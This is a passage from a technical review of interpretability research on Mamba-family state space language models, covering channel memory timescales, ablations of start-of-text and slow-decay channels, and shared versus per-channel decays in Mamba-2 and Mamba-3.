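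The outlines on the plots have a different problem, which is that they depend on how strongly a channel writes as well as on how long its memory lasts. For example, suppose a channel has one state mode, with A = −1 and B = C = 1. With a constant step size of 0.01, a token's weight starts at 0.01 and falls below 0.001 after about 230 tokens. With a step size of 0.001, the channel's memory lasts ten times as long, but its weights never rise above 0.001, so by this measure it has no reach.

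Ye and colleagues also plotted 48 random channels, sorted by how much they retain. The channels range from short to long reach, but they would also do so if reach varied continuously across channels. A histogram of half-lives with two separate peaks would be much stronger evidence of two classes.

The test of different thresholds in Mamba2-1.3B is an indirect check on whether local and global channels form two distinct classes. If a wide gap separated them, moving the threshold within the gap would change nothing, and moving it past the edge would cause a sudden change.

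| θ | Half-life at the threshold | LongBench-E average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 535 tokens | 16.81% |
| 0.05 | 463 tokens | 17.34% |
| 0.01 | 301 tokens | 16.61% |
| 0.001 | 201 tokens | 15.93% |
| 0.0001 | 151 tokens | 15.71% |
| 0.00001 | 120 tokens | 14.87% |

Accuracy declines gradually as the filter includes faster units. Choosing different sample texts to set the cut-offs gives a standard deviation of 0.42 points, so most differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the overall decline is larger. The decline suggests that filtering the faster units does some harm, which is causal evidence that memory length matters. The lack of a sudden drop fits a continuum better than two well-separated groups, though it doesn't rule out two groups.

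These units aren't individual channels either, because Mamba-2 has one decay per head, so all the channels in a head pass or fail the threshold together.

Later work has nevertheless treated the two classes as established. *MambaMIL+* (2025), which applies Mamba to very large microscope images, says that channels in language models "always follow a dual-role pattern". It then ranks its own channels by locality and selects the top K, which would work equally well if locality varied continuously across channels.

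### Too much forgetting or too little?

LongMamba's explanation is that global channels forget too much on long texts. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude the opposite about Mamba-2, that it forgets too little. They tracked how much of the first token's content survives in the first eight heads of layer 38 in a 370-million-parameter model. After 8,000 tokens, the training length, three of the heads still retained more than 99.7%. At that rate, they would take about 1.8 million tokens to lose half of it.

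A head like this accumulates nearly all of its input. Once there are more tokens than state modes, the keys cannot all be perpendicular, so a query for one token also retrieves parts of others. Chen and colleagues found that models with almost perfect passkey retrieval within 8,000 tokens did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000, even when the passkey was near the end. Too much forgetting would not explain the loss of such recent content.

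They then made the trained model forget more. One method multiplied every decay by 0.9999 and every write vector by 0.75. Over 8,000 tokens, the extra decay alone reduces old content to 45% of what would otherwise remain. Another method subtracted the contribution of all tokens outside a sliding window. Both lowered the prediction error on texts longer than the training length, but shrinking the write vectors worsened predictions on short texts.

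LongMamba's success is consistent with both diagnoses. Skipping a token prevents the memory from decaying at that step, which helps if it fades too fast, but also prevents anything from being written to it, which helps if it is too full. Blocking only the decay or only the writing would separate the two explanations. Both problems may also occur in the same model, since some heads forget quickly and others hardly at all.

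Chen and colleagues attribute the excessive retention to training. They trained a Mamba-2 model on 512-token texts, and as training went on, it got better at retrieving passkeys from texts within that length and worse at retrieving them from longer ones. In further experiments, models learned to forget only if the training texts exceeded a certain length, which grew in proportion to the size of the memory. A head that never forgets may therefore be a result of training on short texts, and does not necessarily have a specialised long-range role.

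A third method, *QMambaExtend*, does not divide channels into classes. It attributes Mamba's poor performance on long inputs to step sizes outside the range seen in training, and corrects them with scaling factors chosen for each layer. This extends the usable context from 2,000 tokens to as many as 64,000, again without retraining the weights.

### Blocking slow and fast channels

Factual questions test more directly whether slow channels carry information that a model uses. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) tested Mamba, Mamba-2 and Falcon Mamba on 672 facts that all the models completed correctly, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". The researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in nine consecutive layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the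 right answer.

Endy and colleagues ranked channels by their learned decay parameters, then blocked information flowing directly from the subject to the last token in either the slowest third or the fastest third. Blocking the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking all channels, while blocking the fastest third had little or none. The slow channels therefore carry most of this information. Blocking information from the relation, the first token or the last token itself gave similar results for the slow and fast thirds.

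Endy and colleagues call this analysis correlational. Blocking the channels is an intervention, so it gives causal evidence about these connections, but it doesn't show that slow decay makes the channels important. Part of the result also follows from the definition of a fast channel. If a channel's information about the subject has already decayed by the last token, blocking the connection can't have an effect.

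The ranking also leaves out the step size, as Cao's timescales did, so some channels may be in the wrong third. Any ranking can be split into thirds, so the comparison is not evidence that the channels form separate classes.

### Memory for the first item in a list

People tend to remember the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle, which psychologists call the primacy and recency effects. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found the same pattern in Falcon Mamba 7B, a language model built from Mamba layers. They gave it lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then repeated the start of one statement and checked whether the model could complete it. Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning and end of the list.

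To find the channels behind the primacy effect, they multiplied together each state mode's decays from the second token to the end of the list. A channel counted as long-term memory if more than 70% of its modes, or at least 12 of Mamba's usual 16, retained at least 0.7 of their content. This test is much stricter than LongMamba's average, which a single slow mode can raise above the threshold.

The required half-life again depends on the length of the text. If each statement and its full stop take four tokens, a list of eight statements has 32 tokens, and a mode needs a half-life of about 60 tokens to retain 0.7 over that length. For 32 statements, it would need a half-life of about 250 tokens.

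The qualifying channels clustered in a few layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most such channels, Airlangga and colleagues set the channels' decays to zero "at the timestep of the first triplet", meaning the first subject, relation and object. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels left recall largely intact.

They describe this as blocking early information from entering the channels, but the recurrence shows a different effect. Setting the decay to zero at token s gives

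hₛ = 0 · hₛ₋₁ + Δₛ · Bₛ · xₛ

which erases everything stored before token s. Token s itself still writes normally, and so do all later tokens. Let w₁ to w₄ be what the subject, relation, object and full stop write to a mode with constant decay a. The memory after the full stop then depends on where the decay is zero.

| Token with zero decay | Memory after the full stop |
|---|---|
| None | a³w₁ + a²w₂ + aw₃ + w₄ |
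| Subject | a³w₁ + a²w₂ + aw₃ + w₄ |
| Relation | a²w₂ + aw₃ + w₄ |
| Object | aw₃ + w₄ |
| Full stop | w₄ |

If the text starts with the subject, zeroing the decay there has no effect, because the memory is still empty. Zeroing it at the object clears the subject and relation from memory but keeps the object, which is the answer. Recall could still fail, because the model would have lost the link between the subject and the answer. Some trace of the subject and relation would remain, since the short convolution mixes the last few tokens before the scan.

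The equation also explains why the damage is limited to early items. The intervention happens during the first statement, so it cannot erase anything that enters the memory later, whichever channels it targets. To test whether these channels specialise in early items, one could erase them after a statement in the middle of the list. This would remove every earlier statement if the channels are a general slow memory, but mainly the first if they are specialised.

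The random channels are also a weak control. A channel with a half-life of 5 tokens retains less than 2% of its content after 30 tokens, so it would have lost the first statement even without the erasure, while the chosen channels would have kept most of it. The experiment still shows that recall of the first statement causally depends on content stored in these slow channels.

Slow decay alone, however, cannot produce a primacy effect. Every decay is at most 1, so a mode retains at least as large a fraction of a later token as of an earlier one. With decay alone, recall should therefore improve steadily towards the end of the list. The first item's advantage over the middle ones must have another cause, such as stronger writing or less interference. One result suggests that the empty memory at the start contributes. When Airlangga and colleagues filled the initial memory of layer 31 with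 random numbers between 0 and 1, recall of the middle items improved and the curve became flatter.

The recency effect fits the decay account better, because recent items have had less time to fade. Adding random words between the list and the question lowered recall throughout the list, especially for recent items.

The selected channels are also hard to treat as a fixed class for other reasons. Airlangga and colleagues identified them from a single input, although step sizes depend on the text. In a separate test, the average step size was larger when tokens repeated less often. A channel near the threshold might qualify on one text but not another. In Mamba-1.4B, the largest drop came with a looser rule, which required half of a channel's modes to retain half their content. The drop was smaller for 32 statements, possibly because that model already recalled the first item poorly.

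### Long and short memory inside every channel

A model can also have both kinds of memory in the same channel. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, polarization, as fixing one "channel" at a decay of 1 and another at 0. These "channels" are state modes added to the memory of every inner channel, so each inner channel gets one mode that never forgets and one that forgets almost at once.

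A theorem about recency motivates the permanent mode. If all decays lie strictly between 0 and 1, a token's influence on later outputs within a layer shrinks exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the largest decay. In an image classification test, Wang and colleagues fed a three-layer Mamba small pictures one pixel at a time. Replacing the last 32 of 1,024 pixels with noise cut accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while replacing the first 32 reduced it only to 65.8%.

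The fast mode helps keep the vectors of different tokens distinct. When decays are close to 1, the memory resembles an average over the whole text, so these vectors become hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that a channel needs both large and small decays, but in more than 60% of the channels they measured, the largest and smallest decays differed by less than 0.5.

This figure understates how varied the modes are. With Mamba's starting rates and a step size of 0.001, the slowest mode has a decay of 0.999 and the fastest 0.984. These differ by only 0.015, but the slowest mode's half-life is 16 times the fastest's.

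In Mamba's code, polarization adds entries of 0 and −1,000 to each channel's row of A. The first gives a decay of exp(0) = 1. The second gives exp(−1000Δ), which is practically zero when the step size Δ is 0.01 but still 0.37 when it is 0.001. Wang and colleagues trained small models with these entries and tested how often they could look up values from a list of key–value pairs.

| Added modes | Layers | Accuracy with 256 pairs | Average for 64, 128 and 256 pairs |
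|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 36.00% | 72.06% |
| None | 4 | 33.52% | 71.61% |
| Decay of 1 | 2 | 56.39% | 83.63% |
| Decay of 0 | 2 | 36.55% | 72.10% |
| Decay of 0 | 4 | 52.21% | 81.38% |
| Both | 2 | 54.74% | 83.17% |
| Both | 4 | 81.56% | 93.43% |

In the two-layer models, the permanent mode accounts for almost all of the gain. The fast mode helps only in the deeper models, which fits the idea that it limits averaging across layers. Because Wang and colleagues changed the models before training, this is causal evidence that the added modes improve recall on this task. Some of the improvement may come from extra memory, since the permanent mode also gives each channel one more number to store.

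These results show that a model can benefit from very long and very short memory when every channel has both, so the usefulness of two timescales isn't evidence that Mamba has two classes of channel. The results don't reveal how an ordinary trained Mamba divides its memory.

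## Do particular channels have fixed jobs?

Slow channels keep old content available, but a model could use that content for many purposes. A channel with a fixed job would do the same thing on every text, such as marking where the text begins, and removing it would disrupt that task more than others. Researchers have looked for these channels by studying how models handle the start of a text, recall facts and copy repeated sequences. Most experiments silence hundreds or thousands of channels at once, so they provide more evidence about groups than about any single channel.

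### Channels that react to the start of a text

In Transformers, many attention heads give the first token a large share of their attention, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. It arises because attention weights must add up to one, so any weight a head doesn't need must still go to some token. Jiang and Zhang studied a counterpart in Mamba that they call the state sink, in which step sizes rise disproportionately at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Mamba's step sizes don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the state sink must have a different origin.

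To find the channels involved, Jiang and Zhang ran each model on 30 Wikipedia documents and recorded a, the number inside softplus that determines the step size. For each channel they calculated

rise[c] = (mean of a on tokens of class c) − (mean of a on reference tokens)

for four classes of token: BOS, line breaks, punctuation and words preceded by a space. A channel responds to a class if its rise exceeds 0.5. If it responds only to BOS, it is a BOS specialist, and if it responds to exactly two classes, it is a dual unit. In Mamba-2, where all channels in a head have the same step size, the rule labels heads instead.

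| Model | Units per layer | BOS specialists | Dual units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 1,536 channels | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Mamba-370M | 2,048 channels | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 4,096 channels | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 5,120 channels | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Mamba-2 130M | 24 heads | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 64 heads | 8.2% | 26.9% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 80 heads | 5.0% | 35.4% |

Jiang and Zhang chose 0.5 because softplus(0.5) is about 0.97, which they treat as an "on" gate. But they apply this threshold to a difference in a, not to a itself. A channel whose a rises from −6 to −5.4 at BOS therefore qualifies, although its step size grows only from 0.0025 to 0.0045. So a specialist may write very little at the start of a text.

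Specialist channels are also concentrated in certain layers. In the smallest Mamba, they make up 76% of the first layer but only 0.5% of the median layer. In the largest Mamba, they make up 92.9% of one layer. When nearly every channel in a layer has the same label, the label describes the layer more than it describes any particular channel.

Other ways of measuring a sink pick out mostly different channels. Jiang and Zhang compared their labels with four alternatives: how much of a channel's memory survives over a text, how extreme its inputs are, how often a exceeds 0.7, and its learned decay parameter. They measured overlap as the number of channels two sets share, divided by the number of distinct channels in the two sets combined. They had predicted that at least three of the alternatives would overlap with the labels by more than 0.4, but the overlaps were 0.07 to 0.15, compared with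 about 0.05 by chance. At an overlap of 0.15, each of two equal-sized sets shares about 26% of its channels with the other.

### Silencing the specialists in Mamba

Jiang and Zhang silenced the specialists by setting their gates to zero in every layer. This raised Mamba-130M's error at the start of a text by 3.76 nats more than silencing the same number of random channels did, both on Wikipedia and on the Pile, a more varied collection of texts. For Mamba-2.8B, the difference was 2.13 nats on Wikipedia and 1.64 on the Pile. The specialists matter as a group for predicting the start of a text, but the group contains about 7,200 channels in Mamba-130M and 96,000 in Mamba-2.8B.

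In the first layer of Mamba-130M, 1,167 of the 1,536 channels are specialists. That leaves only 369 from which to draw random controls, so the controls can't fully match the specialists. Silencing the specialists in this layer alone did 46% as much damage as silencing them in every layer. Some of the difference between silencing specialists and silencing random channels may therefore come from losing three quarters of the first layer, whatever those channels do.

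The controls also match the number of channels but not the size of the disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested how much this can matter in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines Mamba and attention layers. They replaced a block's output with its average, then repeated the experiment with that change shuffled across channels, which kept its size but broke its link to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled changes reduced accuracy almost equally, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, a Transformer, the real change reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the method can detect when a block's content matters. The experiment shows that damage alone isn't enough to determine what a component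 contributed, although removing a MambaVision block lowers accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, and language models may behave differently.

Jiang and Zhang used a magnitude-matched control in one test, which hid a "needle" sentence in a 1,024-token text. Mamba-2.8B retrieved the sentence in all 30 trials, both when intact and with one random set of channels silenced. It failed every trial when the researchers silenced the BOS specialists, and also when they instead silenced the non-specialists with the largest average magnitude of a in each layer. Retrieval in Mamba therefore also depends heavily on channels without the BOS label. In Mamba-2 2.7B, silencing the specialists destroyed retrieval, but silencing the magnitude-matched heads left it intact.

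Slow channels, meaning those with long memories, may explain Mamba's result. At the start of training, a lies between about −6.9 and −2.3, so the channels where a is largest in magnitude have the smallest step sizes. If the measured magnitudes include the learned offset, the control set may contain many slow channels, which Airlangga and colleagues linked to recall of early items.

Another intervention fixed the specialists' gates at a constant positive value instead of zero. The damage, relative to random channels, rose to 26.62 nats in Mamba-130M. Jiang and Zhang interpret this as support for the specialists having a role in Mamba's selective mechanism, but guessing evenly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would give an error of only 10.8 nats. The altered model assigns high probability to wrong tokens, which suggests that the intervention puts it in a state that never occurs in normal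 use.

### Different heads, similar damage

The second set of Mamba-2 heads mentioned earlier consists of the most active heads. Silencing them did at least as much damage as silencing the BOS specialists. Each set has 254 heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 13 of them shared, and 251 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 11 of them shared. Jiang and Zhang also silenced the shared heads alone, and each set without them. The table gives the extra error in nats, compared with silencing the same number of random heads.

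| Heads silenced | 1.3B, start of text | 1.3B, line breaks | 2.7B, start of text | 2.7B, line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Most active heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most active without shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

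Jiang and Zhang conclude that such a search finds "a circuit, not *the* circuit". The table supports a somewhat narrower conclusion. Line breaks in the larger model are the only case where both sets still do more damage than random heads without the shared heads. In the smaller model, the specialists do less damage than random heads when the shared heads are left out, so their effect depends on the 11 heads that the other search also found. The effect of the most active heads at the start of a text in the larger model depends on the shared heads in the same way.

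The 13 shared heads are 0.25% of the larger model's 5,120 heads, but silencing them raises the loss by 1.26 nats at the start of a text and by 3.40 nats at line breaks. They are the smallest group in the study with a large effect, though the experiment doesn't show what they do.

The specialists' apparent job also depends on the corpus. When Jiang and Zhang silenced these heads in Mamba-2 2.7B, the error on Wikipedia rose by 1.73 nats at the start of a text and by 7.32 at line breaks. On the Pile, the increases were 2.39 and 1.64. The heads look more like line-break heads on Wikipedia and more like start-of-text heads on the Pile. Jiang and Zhang suggest that Wikipedia's regular layout links the two kinds of boundary, while line breaks in the Pile have many uses, such as ending lines of code or verse.

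Heads that respond to the same tokens can also have different functions. The dual heads' responses to BOS and to line breaks have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but random heads matched for number and depth reach 0.82 to 0.86. On Wikipedia, compared with silencing random heads, silencing the larger model's dual heads did 5.79 nats less damage at line breaks, while silencing the specialists did 7.42 nats more.

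### The step size or the output?

If these units mattered because their step sizes rise at BOS, removing the rise should cause most of the increase in error. Jiang and Zhang tested this by changing only the specialists' step sizes. The numbers below are increases in error, in nats, on the first eight tokens of Wikipedia texts.

| Model | Step size set to zero | Step size held at its median | Output silenced |
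|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

With line breaks included, changing the step size moved Mamba-2's error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

The "zero" column combines two different interventions. In Mamba, the whole step size becomes zero, so the scan reduces to hₜ = hₜ₋₁. The memory starts empty and stays empty, which leaves only the skip term. This causes most of the damage that silencing the channel does, which suggests that the channel's memory matters at the start of a text, not only its skip term. In Mamba-2, only the part of the step size that depends on the text becomes zero. The learned offset remains, so the head still updates its memory and decays old content at a constant rate.

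Holding the step size at its median is a closer comparison, and it makes the two designs look more alike than Jiang and Zhang suggest. It raises Mamba-130M's loss by only 0.30 nats, compared with 3.97 for silencing the output. In both designs, the rise in step size that identifies the specialists accounts for little of their importance at the start of a text. Line breaks are an exception in Mamba-2.8B, where holding the step size at its median raises the loss by 3.03 nats and silencing the output raises it by only 0.62.

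### Do shared step sizes explain Mamba-2's results?

Jiang and Zhang suggest that the designs differ because of how they assign step sizes. In Mamba, each channel has its own step size, so one channel can react to BOS and another to line breaks. In Mamba-2 2.7B, the 64 channels in each head share one step size, and a layer has only 80 heads. Each head may therefore have to react to several kinds of boundary, and the sets of heads that react to different boundaries would then overlap.

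Averaging over random groups of channels doesn't reproduce Mamba-2's pattern. To check whether averaging over larger units alone could produce it, Jiang and Zhang sorted the channels of Mamba-2.8B into random buckets and labelled each bucket by its average response. With 64 channels per bucket, 29.2% of the buckets were BOS specialists and 28.0% were dual, almost the same as for single channels, compared with 5.0% and 35.4% in Mamba-2.

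Jiang and Zhang acknowledge a weakness in this control. Random buckets of 64 channels all resemble the average of their layer, so either all the buckets in a layer get a label or none do. Trained heads can differ much more. Mamba and Mamba-2 also differ in the number of channels per head, the number of state modes and possibly the training data. To isolate the effect of shared step sizes, one would have to train two models that differ only in whether their channels share step sizes.

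A Transformer attention head also applies one attention pattern to all its channels, yet only 2% to 12% of the heads in four Pythia models were dual. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Jiang and Zhang labelled the heads by how strongly they attend to BOS from each kind of boundary token, and used a different threshold. Still, sharing one pattern across a head doesn't seem to be enough to produce many dual units.

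### Factual recall and the first token

Endy and colleagues grouped channels by their learned decay parameters, which stay the same for every text. Blocking the slowest-decaying third did nearly as much damage to factual recall as blocking all channels, but only when the blocked information came from the subject of the sentence. This gives slow channels a specific role as a group, and the researchers found the same pattern in every Mamba and Mamba-2 model they tested. But the group is large, about 15,000 channels across nine layers in Mamba-2.8B. They also didn't try blocking a random third, so their results don't show how much of the damage would remain if the channels were chosen without regard to decay.

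The effect of blocking information also depends on the layer. In Mamba and Falcon Mamba, blocking the last token's connection to itself through the scan lowered the probability of the right answer in earlier layers, but raised it to nearly 1 in the final layers, regardless of its original probability. Endy and colleagues don't explain why, but the result shows that a connection can strongly affect an answer without helping to produce it.

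When Endy and colleagues blocked information from the first token, it made little difference in these models, unlike in GPT-2. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) did find a strong first-token sink in Falcon Mamba 7B. They sampled 200 channels per layer and counted those whose attention-like matrices gave the first token a weight above a threshold. The share of such channels rose with depth, and the first token dominated in the last layers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a token can receive a large weight without supplying information that the answer needs, just as attention sinks in Transformers absorb weight that has no other use. Endy and colleagues also blocked only what reached the last token directly, so information from the first token could still reach it through other tokens.

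Nguyen and colleagues also show how channel-by-channel processing could draw activations towards a coordinate axis. They removed the convolution, the activation functions and the input and output matrices from Mamba-2 blocks, then applied blocks with the same weights repeatedly. In most texts, all but one channel of the first token's vector ended up close to zero. In their mathematical model, each channel of this vector grows at a rate set by its own step size, while normalisation keeps the vector's length constant, so one channel ends up much larger than the rest.

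In one theorem, the channel that starts largest comes to dominate, so activations can move toward a channel's axis without that channel having a fixed job. Real Mamba blocks also have full matrices before and after the scan, which mix the channels again in every layer.

### Copying repeated sequences

Induction heads are attention heads in Transformers that help a model continue a repeated sequence. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) looked for channels with a similar function in Mamba-130M, Falcon Mamba 7B and RecurrentGemma 9B, which combines recurrent and attention layers.

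The copying task repeats one token among random ones and measures how much probability the model gives to the tokens that followed it earlier. A harder task, cued recall, contains five three-token episodes such as B-A-H and X-A-M. The middle token is always the same, so after "X A" the model has to use X to choose M over the other endings.

Bajaj and colleagues scored each channel c by

s[c] = average of |u[c] · ∂ log p / ∂u[c]|

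where u is the block's contribution to the residual stream and p is the probability of the correct token. This estimates how much log p would change if u[c] were zero. They then removed the highest-scoring 1%, 5% or 10% of channels, or the same number of random ones. Each cell gives the share of the recall signal lost with the high-scoring channels, followed by the share lost with random ones. A negative number means that the signal grew.

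| Task and model | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, Mamba-130M | 68% / −92% | 98% / 6% | 94% / 58% |
| Copying, Falcon Mamba 7B | 11% / 36% | 93% / 11% | 90% / 39% |
| Copying, RecurrentGemma 9B | −17% / 10% | 68% / 43% | 97% / 59% |
| Cued recall, Mamba-130M | 16% / −70% | 64% / 27% | 82% / 62% |
| Cued recall, RecurrentGemma 9B | −7% / 15% | 65% / 44% | 92% / 70% |

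Removing the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of channels always reduced the copying signal more than removing the same number of random channels. At 1%, this was true only in Mamba-130M, where removing random channels nearly doubled the signal, which suggests the measurements are noisy. Removing a random 10% of channels destroyed 39% to 70% of the signal, so much of the damage at that level isn't specific to the high-scoring channels.

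Bajaj and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a sparse subspace that supports copying, and don't claim that single channels are equivalent to induction heads. The channels they score are coordinates of the residual update, which a full matrix has already mixed, rather than the inner channels that each have their own recurrence. The score also estimates the damage that the ablation measures, so removing high-scoring channels should do more harm than removing random ones in almost any set of axes. Repeating the procedure with randomly rotated axes would show whether the original axes concentrate the copying signal more than others do.

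*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) gives evidence that much smaller units have fixed jobs. It describes two kinds of head that together perform retrieval. A gather head condenses each segment of the text, such as an answer option, into the vector of the segment's last token, and an aggregate head combines these summaries to find the answer. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its later layers removed, switching off one such head lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 66% to 25%, the level of random guessing, but the average score on tests of knowledge stayed at 39%.

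Bick and colleagues report the same mechanism in Mamba models, concentrated in a few heads among thousands. These models need more heads for it than Transformers do. In the original Mamba each channel is its own head, so this is the best evidence that individual channels have specific functions. But the clear single-head result comes from a Transformer, and removing its later layers may also have removed heads that could have compensated.

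### How a channel's state modes change roles

Even if a channel as a whole had a fixed job, it might use different parts of its memory for different texts. As described earlier, Bhattacharya kept half of each channel's state modes and found a much smaller error in some layers when choosing them again for every 1,024-token stretch than when keeping one selection throughout. The measurement starts from what mode n contributes to the channel's output:

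mₜ[n] = gateₜ · Cₜ[n] · hₜ[n]

Removing a set of modes causes a squared error of

Σₜ (Σₙ mₜ[n])²

where the inner sum runs over the removed modes. The ratio of the error with newly chosen modes to the error with a fixed selection would be 1 if the important modes never changed. In the most affected layer of each model it was between 0.44 and 0.57.

To find the cause, Bhattacharya held each input-dependent quantity at its average, one at a time, and recalculated the ratio. The numbers are medians over the affected layers in Mamba and over all layers in Mamba-2.

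| Quantity fixed | Mamba-130M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write vector B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read vector C | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size Δ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Fixing B nearly eliminates the changes in which modes matter, while fixing the step size Δ has almost no effect. This is because the scan adds Δ · B[n] · x to mode n for each token, and Δ is the same for all modes of a channel. Doubling Δ doubles what every mode receives, so their shares stay the same, but changing B from (3, 1) to (1, 3) swaps the shares of the two modes. The step size can favour one mode over another only through the decay exp(ΔA[n]). Mamba also uses the same B for all channels in a layer, so a change in B shifts these shares in every channel.

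The step size can determine which tokens a channel stores while having little effect on which modes hold them, so Bhattacharya's result is compatible with the experiments in which the step size matters. When Balasubramanian fixed Mamba's step sizes, weight was no longer concentrated on a few tokens. That measure compares tokens, and the step size strongly affects how much each token contributes to the channel's state. Jiang and Zhang set the step size to zero, which stops a channel from storing anything. Bhattacharya compares modes within one channel, where a common factor cancels out.

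Kousar and Zia found a similar division of labour when they measured accuracy instead. In all the Mamba layers of MambaVision, they replaced the values of Δ (the step size), B and C at each position with their averages over many images. This removed 20% to 32% of what the Mamba layers contributed to accuracy, mainly because of the changes to B and C. Δ behaved mostly as if it had a fixed value at each position in the image.

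The slowest modes change roles most. Bhattacharya measured instability as 4p(1 − p), where p is how often a mode is among the most important half. This measure is 0 for a mode that is always or never in that half and 1 for a mode that is in it half the time. Instability rose from about 0.28 for fast modes to 0.78 for the slowest tenth. Slow modes accumulate input over a long stretch of text, so their contents depend more on the particular text.

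Each kind of text doesn't have its own fixed set of modes either. A linear classifier given the strengths of the modes could distinguish English prose, code and technical text with 99.7% accuracy. But using one fixed set of modes for each kind recovered only 2% to 6% of the improvement in prediction from choosing modes separately for each stretch of text. In Mamba-130M, modes chosen on the first half of a stretch recovered about a quarter of the possible improvement on the second half. The important modes change within a few hundred tokens, even when the kind of text stays the same.

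These measurements rank the modes inside each channel but don't compare channels. A channel could therefore keep the same overall function while the modes that produce its output change.

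## Do models need a separate operator for every channel?

Models don't seem to depend on having a separate operator for every channel. Designers have often shared one operator among dozens of channels, usually with little harm. Separate decays tend to lower prediction error slightly, but sharing has its own advantages, including better recall in some designs.

### What Mamba-2 gave up

Mamba-2 replaced Mamba's separate decays with shared ones, which allowed faster matrix arithmetic and a larger memory. In the 130-million-parameter models, each Mamba-2 layer has 24 decay rates, compared with 24,576 in a Mamba layer. It has 128 state modes per channel instead of 16, so its memory holds 196,608 numbers, eight times as many as Mamba's.

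*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as sacrificing some expressivity for simplicity and faster training. Dao and Gu, who designed both Mamba and Mamba-2, are co-authors. The paper reports that Mamba-2 therefore performs worse than Mamba when both need the same resources to run. Those resources depend mainly on the size of the memory, so Mamba-2 needs its larger memory to make up for less varied decay.

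### What Mamba-3 keeps and changes

Mamba-3 keeps one decay per head and changes other parts of the scan. First, each update writes a blend of the current token and the previous one:

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λₜ)ΔₜαₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + λₜΔₜBₜxₜ

Here α is the head's decay, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the text. Setting λ to 1 gives Mamba-2's update.

Second, the scan rotates pairs of state modes. All modes in a head still fade at the same rate, but each pair turns at its own speed. The rotations let the model track whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, because each 1 can turn a pair by 180 degrees. Mamba-3 solved this task, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

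The third change is an optional multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) version, which uses several write and read vectors per token (four in the main experiments) instead of one of each.

Lahoti and colleagues trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 55.4% for a Transformer, 55.7% for Mamba-2, 56.4% for basic Mamba-3 and 57.6% for its MIMO version. In smaller models, Mamba-3 reached a slightly lower perplexity than Mamba-2 with half as many state modes. Mamba-3 achieved these gains without additional decay rates.

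The MIMO version also makes the channels in a head distinct again. To save parameters, it multiplies each inner channel by four learned weights, one for each write vector. Channel d therefore writes to its state modes in the direction

Σᵣ s[d,r] · Bₜ⁽ʳ⁾

where s holds the learned weights. Two channels with different weights have different operators, even though they forget at the same rate. The scan of basic Mamba-3, like that of Mamba-2, doesn't distinguish the channels in a head. The block also drops the short convolution and the activation function that follows it, which leaves the gate as the main operation that favours the inner axes.

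### One decay per head or per key channel

Qin and colleagues, whose measurements of trained decays appeared earlier, also trained each model twice on about 10 billion tokens, once with a decay for every key channel and once with a single decay per head. Each cell gives the loss with a decay per key channel, then the loss with one per head.

| Decay formula | 160M parameters | 410M parameters | 1.45B parameters |
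|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 2.947 / 2.960 | 2.720 / 2.733 | 2.513 / 2.529 |
| HGRN2 | 2.966 / 2.987 | 2.736 / 2.753 | 2.526 / 2.541 |
| GLA | 2.975 / 3.008 | 2.743 / 2.769 | 2.530 / 2.550 |
| LightNet | 3.027 / 3.032 | 2.784 / 2.787 | 2.561 / 2.574 |

Separate decays gave a lower loss in all 12 comparisons. The extra parameters are unlikely to explain this. By the paper's formula, the low-rank matrices that compute the separate decays add about 4.7 million parameters to the largest model, or 0.3%.

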